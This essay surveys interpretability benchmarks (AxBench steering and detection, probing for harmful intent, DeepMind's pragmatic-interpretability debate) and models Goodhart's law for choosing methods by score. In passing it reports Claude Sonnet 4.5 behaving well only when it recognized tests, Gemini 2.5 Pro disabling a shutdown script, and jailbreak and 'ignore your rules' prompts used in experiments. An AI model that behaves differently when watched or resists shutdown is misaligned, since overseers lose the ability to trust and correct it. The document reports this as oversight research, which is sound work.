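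The win rates support the same conclusion. The supervised steering vector, one of the methods in AxBench, averaged 0.001 at layer 20 of the smaller model, so it almost never scored above zero. It still had a win rate of 32% against the SAE, nearly all from ties, which count as half a win. The SAE must therefore have scored zero on nearly two thirds of the concepts there.

In detection, most of the methods score close together, including a baseline that doesn't use the model's activations. This baseline, a simple classifier that Wu and colleagues trained on word counts, scored 0.914. They attribute its score to statistical quirks of text written by language models. The best vectors scored about 0.94, only slightly above this classifier and the language model that read the text. The ranking changed little when they added 3,600 texts without the concept, which left the concept in only about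 1% of the texts.

AxBench's detection labels depend on what GPT-4o mini was instructed to write, so the text contains everything needed to predict them. The right answer is therefore redundant with behavior, but the task can still show that a tool fails at something easy. When researchers picked latents using training data, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which shows that the dictionary often contained a good detector under a different description.

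### Good detectors can be poor steerers

The probe was among the best detectors but scored 0.098 in steering, below the score of the unsteered models. The toy SAE from the first section shows how this can happen. Bridges had the direction (1, 0, 0) and French had (0.6, 0.8, 0). A good detector of bridges has to ignore French, so the encoder weights for bridges were (1, −0.75, 0), which give French a score of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But steering with these weights adds 1.56 times the bridge direction and subtracts 0.94 times the French one, so it would suppress French as well as promote bridges.

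An SAE can avoid this problem because it has a separate direction for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives this as a reason to treat the decoder's directions, rather than the encoder's weights, as what the SAE has learned. A probe has only one vector for both detection and steering. Difference-in-means also has only one, but if French is equally common in texts with and without bridges, the French parts cancel in the subtraction. This may be why difference-in-means steered better than the probe while detecting equally well.

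The SAE variant needs a different explanation because it steered with the decoder's direction. Picking latents by how well they detect the concept raised the AUROC by 0.22 but slightly lowered the steering score. A latent can respond strongly to a concept in the model's input but have little effect on its output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) instead picked latents by their effect on the output and nearly tripled the SAE's steering score on Gemma-2-9B.

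ReFT-r1 was the only vector method that did well on both tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning detection and steering together may be the key to progress. They trained the supervised steering vector only to steer, and it came last with an average of 0.026, which seemed to support this idea.

Later work points to a more mundane cause. According to Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, the trouble was that training always added the vector at a strength of 1. They compare it with a vector trained toward the same objective at randomly varied strengths:

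| Vector | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at a fixed strength | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Trained at varied strengths | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.630 |

A vector can steer well without being trained to detect concepts, though training for both tasks together has the advantage of producing one direction that does both. One change in training moved the same kind of tool from last place to above ReFT-r1, so a low rank in AxBench is weak evidence against a whole class of methods.

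### How later methods raised the score

The varied strengths came from Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, which shares its first author with AxBench. Their method, RePS, learns from pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. When training adds the vector, the response with the concept should become more probable than the plain one. When training removes the vector's direction from the activations, the plain response should win. The loss is

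−log σ(Δ₊) − log σ(Δ₋)

where σ is the sigmoid function and each Δ is the average log-probability per token of the response that should win, minus that of the other. The winning response gets extra weight if the unsteered model finds it unlikely. A single vector trained this way beat prompting at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, by 0.756 to 0.698. It lost at the other three places, and on the newer Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters it scored 1.230 and 1.269 against 1.486 and 1.547 for prompting.

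Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (*HyperSteer*, 2025) trained a second language model to produce steering vectors for the first. It takes a description of the concept and the first model's activations on the user's request, and outputs a vector for that request. They trained it on about 16,000 AxBench concepts to make the example responses more probable. It scored slightly higher than prompting on concepts from its training. On new concepts, it scored 0.608 and 0.934 on the two Gemma models, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting.

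Two methods from May 2026 did better. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained vectors to copy what a prompt does. They run the model on the same response with and without a steering prompt, and the difference between the two sets of activations is the prompt's effect. At every layer, their prompt steering replacement (PSR) then adds

ReLU(x·w + b) z

to the activation, where z is the steering vector and the first factor decides how strongly to apply it at each token. Training makes the resulting activations as close as possible to the prompted ones.

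Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, gave up the fixed vector altogether. Their method, FLAS (flow-based activation steering), trains a small network v that looks at an activation x, its context and the description c of the concept, and proposes a direction in which to move. The method takes a short step, looks again and repeats, three times in all:

x ← x + (T/3) v(x, t, c)

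Here t is the time within the movement and T sets the overall strength. Jin and colleagues used T = 2 for every concept, so they did not have to choose a strength for each one. FLAS also worked on concepts it had not seen, scoring 1.015 on the smaller model and 1.113 on the larger one. Jin and colleagues describe it as the first learned method to beat prompting consistently.

Scores at layer 20 of both models, on concepts from the training data, have risen as follows:

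| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, one vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

Bao and colleagues add a vector only at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, and they train its strength together with its direction. Their method scored 0.905 on Gemma-2-9B. In a test with 100 concepts on the larger Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 1.102, compared with 1.060 for prompting.

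Some of these gains made the tool harder to interpret. A steering vector for Gemma-2-2B is a list of 2,304 numbers, but HyperSteer produces its vectors with a network that starts as a copy of the steered model with its later layers removed. To understand how HyperSteer arrives at a vector, a researcher would have to explain a second language model.

The AxBench score also doesn't reflect much of the damage steering does. Bao and colleagues steered models as the models solved school math problems. Gemma-2-9B got 93% right without steering, 88.6% with a steering prompt, and 8.6% with a conventional vector added at every token. The same kind of vector scored 0.821 on AxBench, where the judge only checks that a short response is fluent and relevant.

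Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured such side effects for 23 methods, with tests of knowledge, math, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. Some activation methods beat prompting on AxBench's own score, but none expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall. On Gemma-2-2B, they also gave the instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall score, and FLAS kept 43%. Yang and colleagues seem to have trained FLAS on only 500 concepts, while Jin and colleagues used 16,000, which may explain part of the loss.

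### What prompting's win shows

Prompting beat every vector at steering in the original AxBench comparison. The steering score measures control of outputs, so this result doesn't show that the vectors describe the model badly. A prompt doesn't describe what happens inside the model, so it can't be a better description than a vector.

An accurate description can also give poor control. Suppose a researcher has correctly found the direction for apple trees at layer 20, but the model determines the topic of its answer at layer 12. Steering at layer 20 might be too late to produce a sensible answer about them. Prompting also has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen write that the comparison "can seem unfair" for this reason, but they accept that the comparison matters for most practical uses.

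Heyman and Vandeputte's work suggests that a good steering direction can also score poorly because it is applied at the wrong strength. A prompt also changes activations, and they found that it changes them strongly at some tokens and barely at others. The usual steering vector is added with equal strength at every token. In the layer where researchers add it, the activations end up further from the prompted ones than they would be without steering, though later layers partly correct this.

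Steering strength is probably only part of the explanation. When Heyman and Vandeputte let the strength of a single-layer vector vary by token, its score rose from 0.504 to 0.618 on the smaller model but only from 0.633 to 0.667 on the larger one. With their other training objective, varying the strength made almost no difference on the larger model.

In AxBench's defense, one can reply that researchers had offered steering as an alternative to prompting and fine-tuning, so it should be judged by how well it controls a model. This seems right, because someone who wants a model to mention apple trees has no reason to prefer a method that scores 0.165 to one that scores 0.894 just because the first has a more interesting theory behind it.

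Steering results are evidence about a model's internal structure when they are compared with no steering or with steering in a random direction. If a latent represents apple trees in a way that the model uses when writing, steering with it should usually bring up apple trees more often than either control does. The main steering results in AxBench include neither control. An unsteered model scores about 0.16. Compared with that score, ReFT-r1's directions clearly affected the output, the difference-in-means directions probably did, and the SAE latents chosen by their descriptions mostly did not. The SAE result counts against the pairing of description and latent, and results with other ways of choosing latents suggest that the choice caused much of the problem. The gap between any of these methods and prompting adds nothing to this evidence.

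The same caution applies now that some activation methods beat prompting. Jin and colleagues found that FLAS scored 0.837 with one step and 1.015 with three, and that its paths through activation space curve. They take this as a sign that the common picture of concepts as straight directions may be incomplete. But the paths come from a network trained to produce a certain kind of text, and Gemma's own activations may never move that way. Good control also doesn't seem to require curved paths, since Heyman and Vandeputte got 1.053 on the larger model, close to prompting's 1.075, by adding one constant vector at every layer.

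Judging a method as a way to control models also means testing it under the conditions in which people would use it. In AxBench's steering test, the user never tries to undo the steering. In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues also gave models 20 rules about what to leave out of their answers, then tested whether the models still followed them when the user said to ignore them. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, a RePS vector scored 0.734 and a prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.275. Prompting scored higher than RePS, 1.258 to 1.031, when the same model was tested on ordinary AxBench concepts with user messages rewritten to draw out each concept. When the rules were given in a prompt, telling the model to ignore them worked better on larger models, because models that are better at following instructions also follow the instruction to ignore the rules.

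## How task results changed which methods researchers use

Goodhart's law matters here only if researchers choose their methods by the scores. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the leading teams in the field, did so at least in part. The team had released the SAEs that AxBench tested and had spent much of 2024 on SAE research. It cut this work back after SAEs lost to simpler methods on several practical tasks.

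### Probing when the data is poor

An ordinary linear probe is hard to beat when researchers have plenty of clean labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) therefore used 113 datasets to compare methods under four harder conditions: few examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts.

Researchers expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to help when training probes on few labeled texts. With 20 labeled texts and 2,304 numbers in each activation, a linear probe can fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones, so a perfect fit doesn't guarantee that the probe will work on other texts. A probe limited to a few SAE latents has less freedom to fit arbitrary labels. If each latent stands for a real concept, this probe should be more likely to find the right rule.

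SAE probes beat the other methods on some datasets, but researchers can use several methods together, so it is more useful to know whether adding SAEs to the others improves the results. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with ensembles, which combine several methods, and found no way of including SAEs that consistently beat ensembles without them.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly seemed to have an advantage in early results, which disappeared when the team searched harder for a strong baseline. For example, taking each latent's highest value anywhere in a text sometimes beat a linear probe that used a single token, but it did not reliably beat a probe that learned which tokens to attend to. The team also found a latent that tracked whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as the dataset's own labels, many of which were wrong.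 This looked like a real discovery, but simpler methods could also expose bad labels.

The study is a good argument for strict comparisons. If the team had stopped at the weaker baselines, it would have recommended SAEs for advantages they did not have. But the study measures only label prediction, so it can't show whether the latents describe the model correctly.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task more relevant to safety. They wanted to detect prompts that ask for something harmful, even when the prompt includes a jailbreak, which is text meant to make the model comply. They labeled each prompt by what the user wanted, not by whether the model refused.

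The team trained probes on one set of prompts and tested them on another with different sources and different tricks:

| | Training | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and an adversarial suffix | Two other jailbreak prompts |
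| Harmless requests about harmful text | Count its words; ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals; find synonyms for its key words |

The last row contains prompts that look harmful but aren't. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 examples in the shifted set. The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

The linear probe on the whole activation was nearly perfect on both sets, including the shifted one, where the team had expected an SAE probe to do better. They reasoned that a few latents for danger or violence should carry over to new jailbreaks, while a linear probe could also pick up accidental features of the training prompts. But SAE probes with about 20 latents did well on new prompts of the same kind and clearly worse on the shifted ones, and the best single latent could not even fit the training data.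 Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The comparison was unfair to SAEs in one way. The team had used them to look for flaws in the data and found that one of the best latents for separating the two training sources responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed such differences, so the linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this but think they could have found the flaws without SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

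The reason the SAEs did worse than the probe is harder to identify. The model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while the probe combines many concepts into a useful detector. Or the model might have the concept and the SAE might have missed it. In a further experiment, linear probes did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activation, so the SAE had discarded some relevant information. But this does not establish how much of the gap came from bad latents.

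Smith and colleagues wrote that, whatever the cause, the result was evidence against SAEs as a practical tool. Judging a method by its results is a reasonable way to choose a detector, but an SAE could then lose support even if it described the model correctly.

### The decision to do less SAE research

After these results, the DeepMind team deprioritized fundamental SAE research and moved toward topics such as comparing models before and after training and studying model organisms of deception. The team also suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

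Smith and colleagues based their decision on more than the harmful-intent experiment. They also cited the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, AxBench's steering results and poor results on unlearning. Scores clearly influenced the decision, since most of the evidence came from tasks, but the team also cited structural faults in the dictionaries, such as absorption and latents that often stay inactive when their concept is present.

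The results were also not fully independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the 113-dataset study and the harmful-intent experiment, and Nanda also co-authored SAEBench. A fairly small group therefore designed several of the tests, interpreted the results and changed its own research in response. This makes the results weaker evidence that the whole field chose methods by task performance than if a similar number of separate teams had reached the same conclusion. The overlap doesn't make the results wrong, though, and these researchers had good reason to want SAEs to do well.

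The team did not abandon SAEs, which it still expected to be useful for exploring unexplained behavior and finding flaws in datasets. But it gave up the hope that a little more work would make them a general solution.

### The case for judging by tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, draws on this experience to advise researchers to start with a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well. They then choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

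The team's main reason for testing methods on tasks is that researchers easily fool themselves. In 2024 it found SAE designs that reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity. But perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and the team couldn't tell how much more useful a smaller error made an SAE. It could, however, test the claim that SAE probes would hold up better on unfamiliar prompts, and that claim turned out to be largely false. The team believes it would have struggled to decide confidently about SAEs without such tests.

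The DeepMind researchers' leading example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic measured a 0% rate of misaligned behavior on its usual tests. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not do better. The DeepMind researchers write that a year earlier they would have expected SAEs to make this easier.

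Here an internal tool changed what the behavioral test could reveal. The original transcripts showed no misalignment, so the result provided new information. It isn't conclusive, because the vector might have contained something related to misalignment and caused the bad behavior directly. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely but worth checking.

The team also argues that tasks can test more than practical usefulness. In one example, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and others try to discover it. In another, someone claims that a single direction controls refusal and predicts that the model will stop refusing if that direction is removed. The team says the final evidence should not depend on interpretability concepts, so it prefers evidence that a vector increases blackmail to evidence that a latent has a convincing description.

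This means that internal structure can count for more than it does in a test with labeled texts. For example, a researcher who understands the Fourier method in the adding network from the first section could predict how the network's answers will change when someone removes part of it. Structure counts as long as it affects the result of at least one experiment that the researchers think to run.

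The advice also includes trying the simplest methods first, such as reading what the model writes, to avoid redundant tools. The DeepMind team did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its math problems or allow the shutdown. When the team changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. A white-box tool that only repeated this explanation would have added nothing. The harmful-intent experiment, by contrast, compared SAEs with linear probes, and a probe can outperform an SAE even if reading the prompt would give the same answer.

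### Disagreement over which tasks count

In an exchange with Nanda in March 2025, Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected to the conclusions about SAEs. Marks was glad that researchers were testing their methods on practical tasks but thought they had often picked the wrong tasks.

Marks argued that even if an SAE decomposed a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe using only a few of its latents might generalize no better than a linear probe. The experiment tests whether a classifier works better when it depends on few concepts, and this could be false however good the SAE is. If it is false, the result is a reason to expect less from interpretability on such tasks, but not a reason to prefer another interpretability method. Marks doesn't count a linear probe as an interpretability method if researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine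 its direction.

Nanda replied that the decision rested on many results, and that if SAEs are meant to be useful, they should help with a task as important as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have accepted a close second place, but took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs lacked the right concepts, either because harmful intent was not a true concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. Only the second explanation would mean that the SAE describes the model poorly.

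Another commenter in the discussion with Marks suggested that the model might use a concept slightly different from the human concept of harmful intent, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent". If the two concepts agreed on 98% of prompts, an SAE that found the model's concept exactly would get 77 of the 3,850 shifted prompts wrong, and a probe trained on human labels could beat it. The commenter proposed using SAEs to predict the model's future behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse. That would at least compare the SAE with the model rather than with people's labels.

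Marks thought interpretability would be most valuable where no available data isolates what researchers want to find. In one of Marks's examples, the professor-or-nurse task that SAEBench also uses for its SCR metric, a probe can't learn from the labels whether to track profession or gender. But a person can look at the latents the probe depends on, recognize the ones for gender and remove them. Unlike an ordinary sparse probing test, this makes use of people's ability to understand the latents.

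Even on this task, researchers got good results with the simpler method of deleting gendered words from the text. Marks accepted that the task was easier than it had seemed, though a harder version might still need interpretability. The episode shows how hard it is to design a task that rewards knowledge of a model's internals, because information that seems hidden is often visible in the text.

A broader objection to competing for the highest score in interpretability is that no score directly measures whether someone has understood a network. In much of machine learning, researchers can try ideas they barely understand because a reliable benchmark will eliminate the bad ones. Accuracy on new images, for example, measures image classification quite directly. Interpretability researchers who rely on a benchmark to catch their mistakes may accept a plausible but false account of a network.

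*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay that criticizes DeepMind's approach, predicts that understanding will lose out if the field tries to reward it alongside successful interventions. Interventions can be scored with a number, and in the essay's words, "the metric one eats the other". This is plausible, but it isn't what happened in the harmful-intent experiment, where SAEs did worse on a measure that their own supporters had expected them to do better on.

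### Noticing when a task has stopped working

Google DeepMind acknowledges that its proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law. Its example is a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark of these admissions and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to look for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal, test their methods on different data, and replace the task when it no longer fits the goal.

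The advice doesn't include a way to tell when that has happened. To discover that the lie detector misses strategic deception, researchers need reliably labeled examples of it, which they could have put in the original benchmark if they had them. Trying different data helps only with failures that researchers can already produce and recognize. The team does accept that some problems have no adequate proxy yet, and recommends waiting to study those until models change.

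Lindsey's work on evaluation awareness shows how a score can stop being informative sooner than expected. Many steering vectors completely stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it might be in a test but did not lead to blackmail. On a benchmark that counted these mentions, they would have tied for first place with the vectors that did reveal bad behavior. Scoring vectors by the rate of blackmail would have been worse, because researchers could then have selected vectors that caused the blackmail rather than revealed it.

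Lindsey mostly uses objective tasks to check a finding at the end and is wary of relying on them during the research. The DeepMind team considers this approach unusually successful but doubts that most researchers could copy it, because Lindsey's group has early access to new models and good judgment about what to pursue. The team thinks other researchers are more likely to spend months on an interesting idea that leads nowhere.

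A commenter on the DeepMind essay raised the more basic concern that requiring a practical goal in advance would discourage the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. The DeepMind team agrees that part of the field should work without such a goal, though its members disagree somewhat about how much. It argues only that curiosity-driven research already gets more than its share because researchers enjoy it.

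### What researchers chose next

Many researchers have since moved away from SAEs, though not always because of scores. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an outsider's guide from September 2026, reports that SAEs generally failed to beat simpler methods in practical work. It also gives reasons unrelated to task results: different teams' dictionaries for the same model disagreed, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. Goodfire announced in a February 2026 notice attached to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that it had retired its SAE demo and programming interface, but gave no reason.

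Google DeepMind's team had stopped treating new SAE designs as a priority but still wanted other researchers to have the tools. In December 2025, it released Gemma Scope 2, a larger collection of SAEs than before. The collection covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, the nested design that led on five of SAEBench's eight metrics. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the design was chosen because it reduces absorption, and doesn't mention that it also led on sparse probing and concept removal. A benchmark probably influenced the choice, since researchers had measured the improvement in absorption, but the stated reason was to reduce a known fault in the dictionary. In March, Smith and colleagues had recommended this kind of research, in which researchers find a fault, work out its cause, and check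 that a change fixes it.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality. Its evaluation relies mainly on reconstruction, how often latents are active, and automated interpretability. This is a little awkward, because the team's essay from the same month rejects reconstruction error as a proxy task.

Another choice in Gemma Scope 2 better illustrates the Goodhart worry. Smith and colleagues had noticed that latents active on more than 10% of tokens often seemed impossible to interpret, so they tried adding a training penalty on frequent latents. Reconstruction got slightly worse, but automated interpretability scores that gave frequent latents more weight tended to improve. A reader objected that some of these latents might reflect things that really are that common in the model, in which case splitting them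 into rarer pieces could make the SAE easier to describe but less accurate. One of the researchers called this "pretty plausible" and said they would probably have checked it further if they had been continuing with SAE work.

Gemma Scope 2 nevertheless uses a strong form of the penalty, which McDougall and colleagues found could remove every latent with a firing frequency above 10%. Their evaluation shows that the frequent latents are gone, but not whether the model used what they represented. If the objection is right, the penalty improved a score but made the description of the model worse.

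In October 2026, studying a network's individual neurons attracted attention as another alternative to SAEs. Researchers had largely given up on this approach because each neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that most neurons can be understood after all. For example, a famous neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed shapes. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

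Cammarata explains many of the remaining mixtures as branches of one idea. A neuron in a language model might first respond to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary study of the open model Qwen3-32B, which thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

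These arguments are about internal structure. Cammarata does not claim that neurons beat probes at detecting concepts or prompts at steering. Under the proposed approach, researchers would map the network first, rather than start with a label such as "deception" and look for a detector, as they would for a benchmark. The reason is that the parts of the network that contribute to deceptive behavior may not match the human concept. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from November 2026, also makes a structural claim, that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

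The share of neurons that someone can explain is also a score, and it depends on what counts as an explanation. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the same network. The increase must come from better tools, looser standards, or both. Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

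Broad descriptions could inflate this share, as they do scores for descriptions of SAE latents. The best protection is to test a description on examples that weren't used to write it, including ones that it implies should not activate the neuron, such as the snail's shell. Even an accurate description of every neuron might not be enough. Nanda points out that a neuron for pointed objects could do something quite different in combination with another neuron, which a list of what each neuron responds to would not reveal.

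## What choosing the top scorer does to the qualities that are not scored

The scores that moved researchers away from SAEs mostly measured label prediction and output control. Choosing methods by these scores could also reduce what researchers learn about internal structure, depending on how the scored qualities correlate with revealing that structure among the methods compared. A small statistical model describes this dependence exactly. Its numbers are invented, so it isn't evidence of what has happened to real methods, but it shows which facts about them would matter.

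### A model of one choice

Suppose researchers compare 100 methods. Each has a quality E, how well it repeats what a model's behavior already shows, and a quality H, how well it reveals internal structure. Both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a method with H = 1 reveals structure better than about 84% of the candidates. The benchmark score is

S = E + 0.3H + noise

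where the noise has a variance of 0.25 and is unrelated to E and H. The benchmark rewards structure, but only 0.3 times as much as it rewards agreement with behavior. The researchers keep the method with the highest S.

Cattle breeders face the same problem, as *Size-biased permutation of a finite sequence with independent and identically distributed terms* (2012) points out: they select animals by genetic makeup, but what they want is the milk yield of the daughters. The statisticians David and Galambos worked out what to expect in the normal case, and *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates their rule. Applied here, it is

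expected H of the winner = cov(H, S) / sd(S) × m

The covariance cov(H, S) is positive if methods with a high H tend to score high, and sd(S) is the standard deviation of the scores. The last factor, m, is the expected maximum of n standard normal values. The winner's score should be m standard deviations above average, and expected H rises by cov(H, S) / sd(S) for each of those standard deviations.

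*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an integral for m, the expected distance of the highest value above the average. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* puts the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 values at 5.015 standard deviations. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, m is half of that, or about 2.51. For ten values, m is 1.54.

If r is the correlation between E and H, then cov(H, S) = 0.3 + r, cov(E, S) = 1 + 0.3r, and var(S) = 1.34 + 0.6r.

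We start with r = 0, where a method's E does not predict its H. The standard deviation of S is 1.16. The top scorer of 100 candidates has an expected E of 1 / 1.16 × 2.51, or about 2.2, and an expected H of 0.3 / 1.16 × 2.51, or about 0.65. Structure improves, but selecting directly by H would give an expected H of 2.51, nearly four times as much. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 raises the expected H only from 0.40 to 0.65.

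If r is −0.5 instead, the standard deviation of S is 1.02, and the winner's expected E is still about 2.1. Its expected H is −0.2 / 1.02 × 2.51, or about −0.5, which is worse than that of a method picked at random. A method with one more unit of H gains 0.3 points from it, but on average also has half a unit less E, so it scores 0.2 lower overall. With only ten candidates, the winner's expected H would be −0.3, so searching more candidates now makes it worse.

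| Correlation between E and H | Expected E of the winner | Expected H of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 2.25 | 1.57 |
| 0 | 2.17 | 0.65 |
| −0.3 | 2.12 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 2.09 | −0.49 |

The sign changes at a correlation of −0.3, where the reward for structure exactly cancels the loss of E that comes with it. The E column hardly changes, so one could not tell which row applies from the winner's performance on behavioral tasks alone.

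These are averages, and individual winners vary a lot. With r = 0, about one winner in four would still have a below-average H, and with r = −0.5, about three in ten would have an above-average H.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

The worry about choosing methods by task scores can therefore mean two things. The weak claim is that such selection improves knowledge of structure much less than it could, which is true if the benchmark barely rewards structure. The strong claim is that selection makes knowledge of structure worse. This is true only if, among the methods researchers actually compare, knowledge of structure trades off against the other qualities the benchmark rewards. If the benchmark gives structure a weight of w, the correlation between the two must be below −w, so any negative correlation is enough when w is zero.

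The correlation between scored and unscored qualities could be positive or negative. Better training data and fewer dead latents should help an SAE with everything, which raises the correlation. The argument that an SAE with the right directions should also detect French assumes a positive correlation, as in the +0.5 row. But a dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and those used for concepts people like to label are not available for anything else, which lowers the correlation. Trade-offs do occur between measured qualities. For example, Matryoshka SAEs have slightly worse reconstruction but much less absorption.

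Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reach the same condition in general form. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, both normal. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance. Among candidates that score above a high threshold t, the expected goal is then close to

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × t

Here the goal is H, and the discrepancy is everything else in the score, E − 0.7H + noise. So c = r − 0.7 and a + c = 0.3 + r, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the goal always improves if it varies more than the discrepancy does. This guarantee doesn't apply to the model above, where b is 1.74 even at r = 0, and it would rarely apply to a benchmark that mostly measures something other than the goal.

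They call one outcome benign, in which the goal keeps rising with the score but the correlation between the two falls to zero among the very top scorers. The r = 0 case is an example. A method's presence in the top group then tells us something about structure, but its rank within the group tells us much less.

The model also assumes that the 100 candidates are independent. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023), which uses the same mathematics to correct a winner's inflated score, warns that its correction can go wrong when candidates make correlated predictions. SAEs that differ only in their activation function probably make correlated predictions. A hundred of them may be equivalent to ten or twenty independent candidates, which would move every number in the table closer to zero without changing its sign.

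### When the winner becomes the next starting point

Researchers usually choose more than once, making variants of each winner and choosing among them. Suppose the variants in each round are spread around the current winner as the original candidates were spread around the average. The winner's E and H carry over to the next round but its noise does not, so each round changes E and H by the same expected amounts. After five rounds, expected H is about 3.2 if the correlation is 0 and −2.5 if it is −0.5. Real changes would be smaller, since variants of one method resemble each other and easy improvements run out.

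The relevant correlation is the one among the changes researchers try, and it could shift over time. Early on, fixing a training bug improves everything. Later, most of the remaining changes might improve one quality while worsening another. If the correlation is +0.5 for the first two rounds, H rises by about 3.1. If it is −0.5 after that, each round lowers H by half a unit, and H would take more than six rounds to fall back to its starting value. During those rounds, selection would be making methods worse at revealing structure, even though they would still look better at it than the old ones.

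### Errors with heavy tails

When the components of a score are normally distributed, they all contribute to a very high score. If the errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential, the highest scores tend to come from a single very large error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about keeping only candidates that score above a threshold. Both assume that the score's error is independent of the goal. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the goal's expected value falls back to its average across all candidates as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value rises without limit as the threshold rises.

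*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* follows the decline in a case where the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law with exponent β. Selection helps at first and then hurts. Among candidates above a high threshold t, one with goal g has an expected score of

t + (t − g) / (β − 2)

With β = 5 and t = 3, among candidates that pass, worthless ones score 4 on average and perfect ones score 3.67. A worthless candidate needs a larger error to pass, and when errors follow a power law, they tend to exceed a larger minimum by more.

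The paper derives a rule of thumb from such cases. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule depends on the goal being bounded. If the goal also has a power-law tail, the harm in the paper's example begins only at about the top one in four million.

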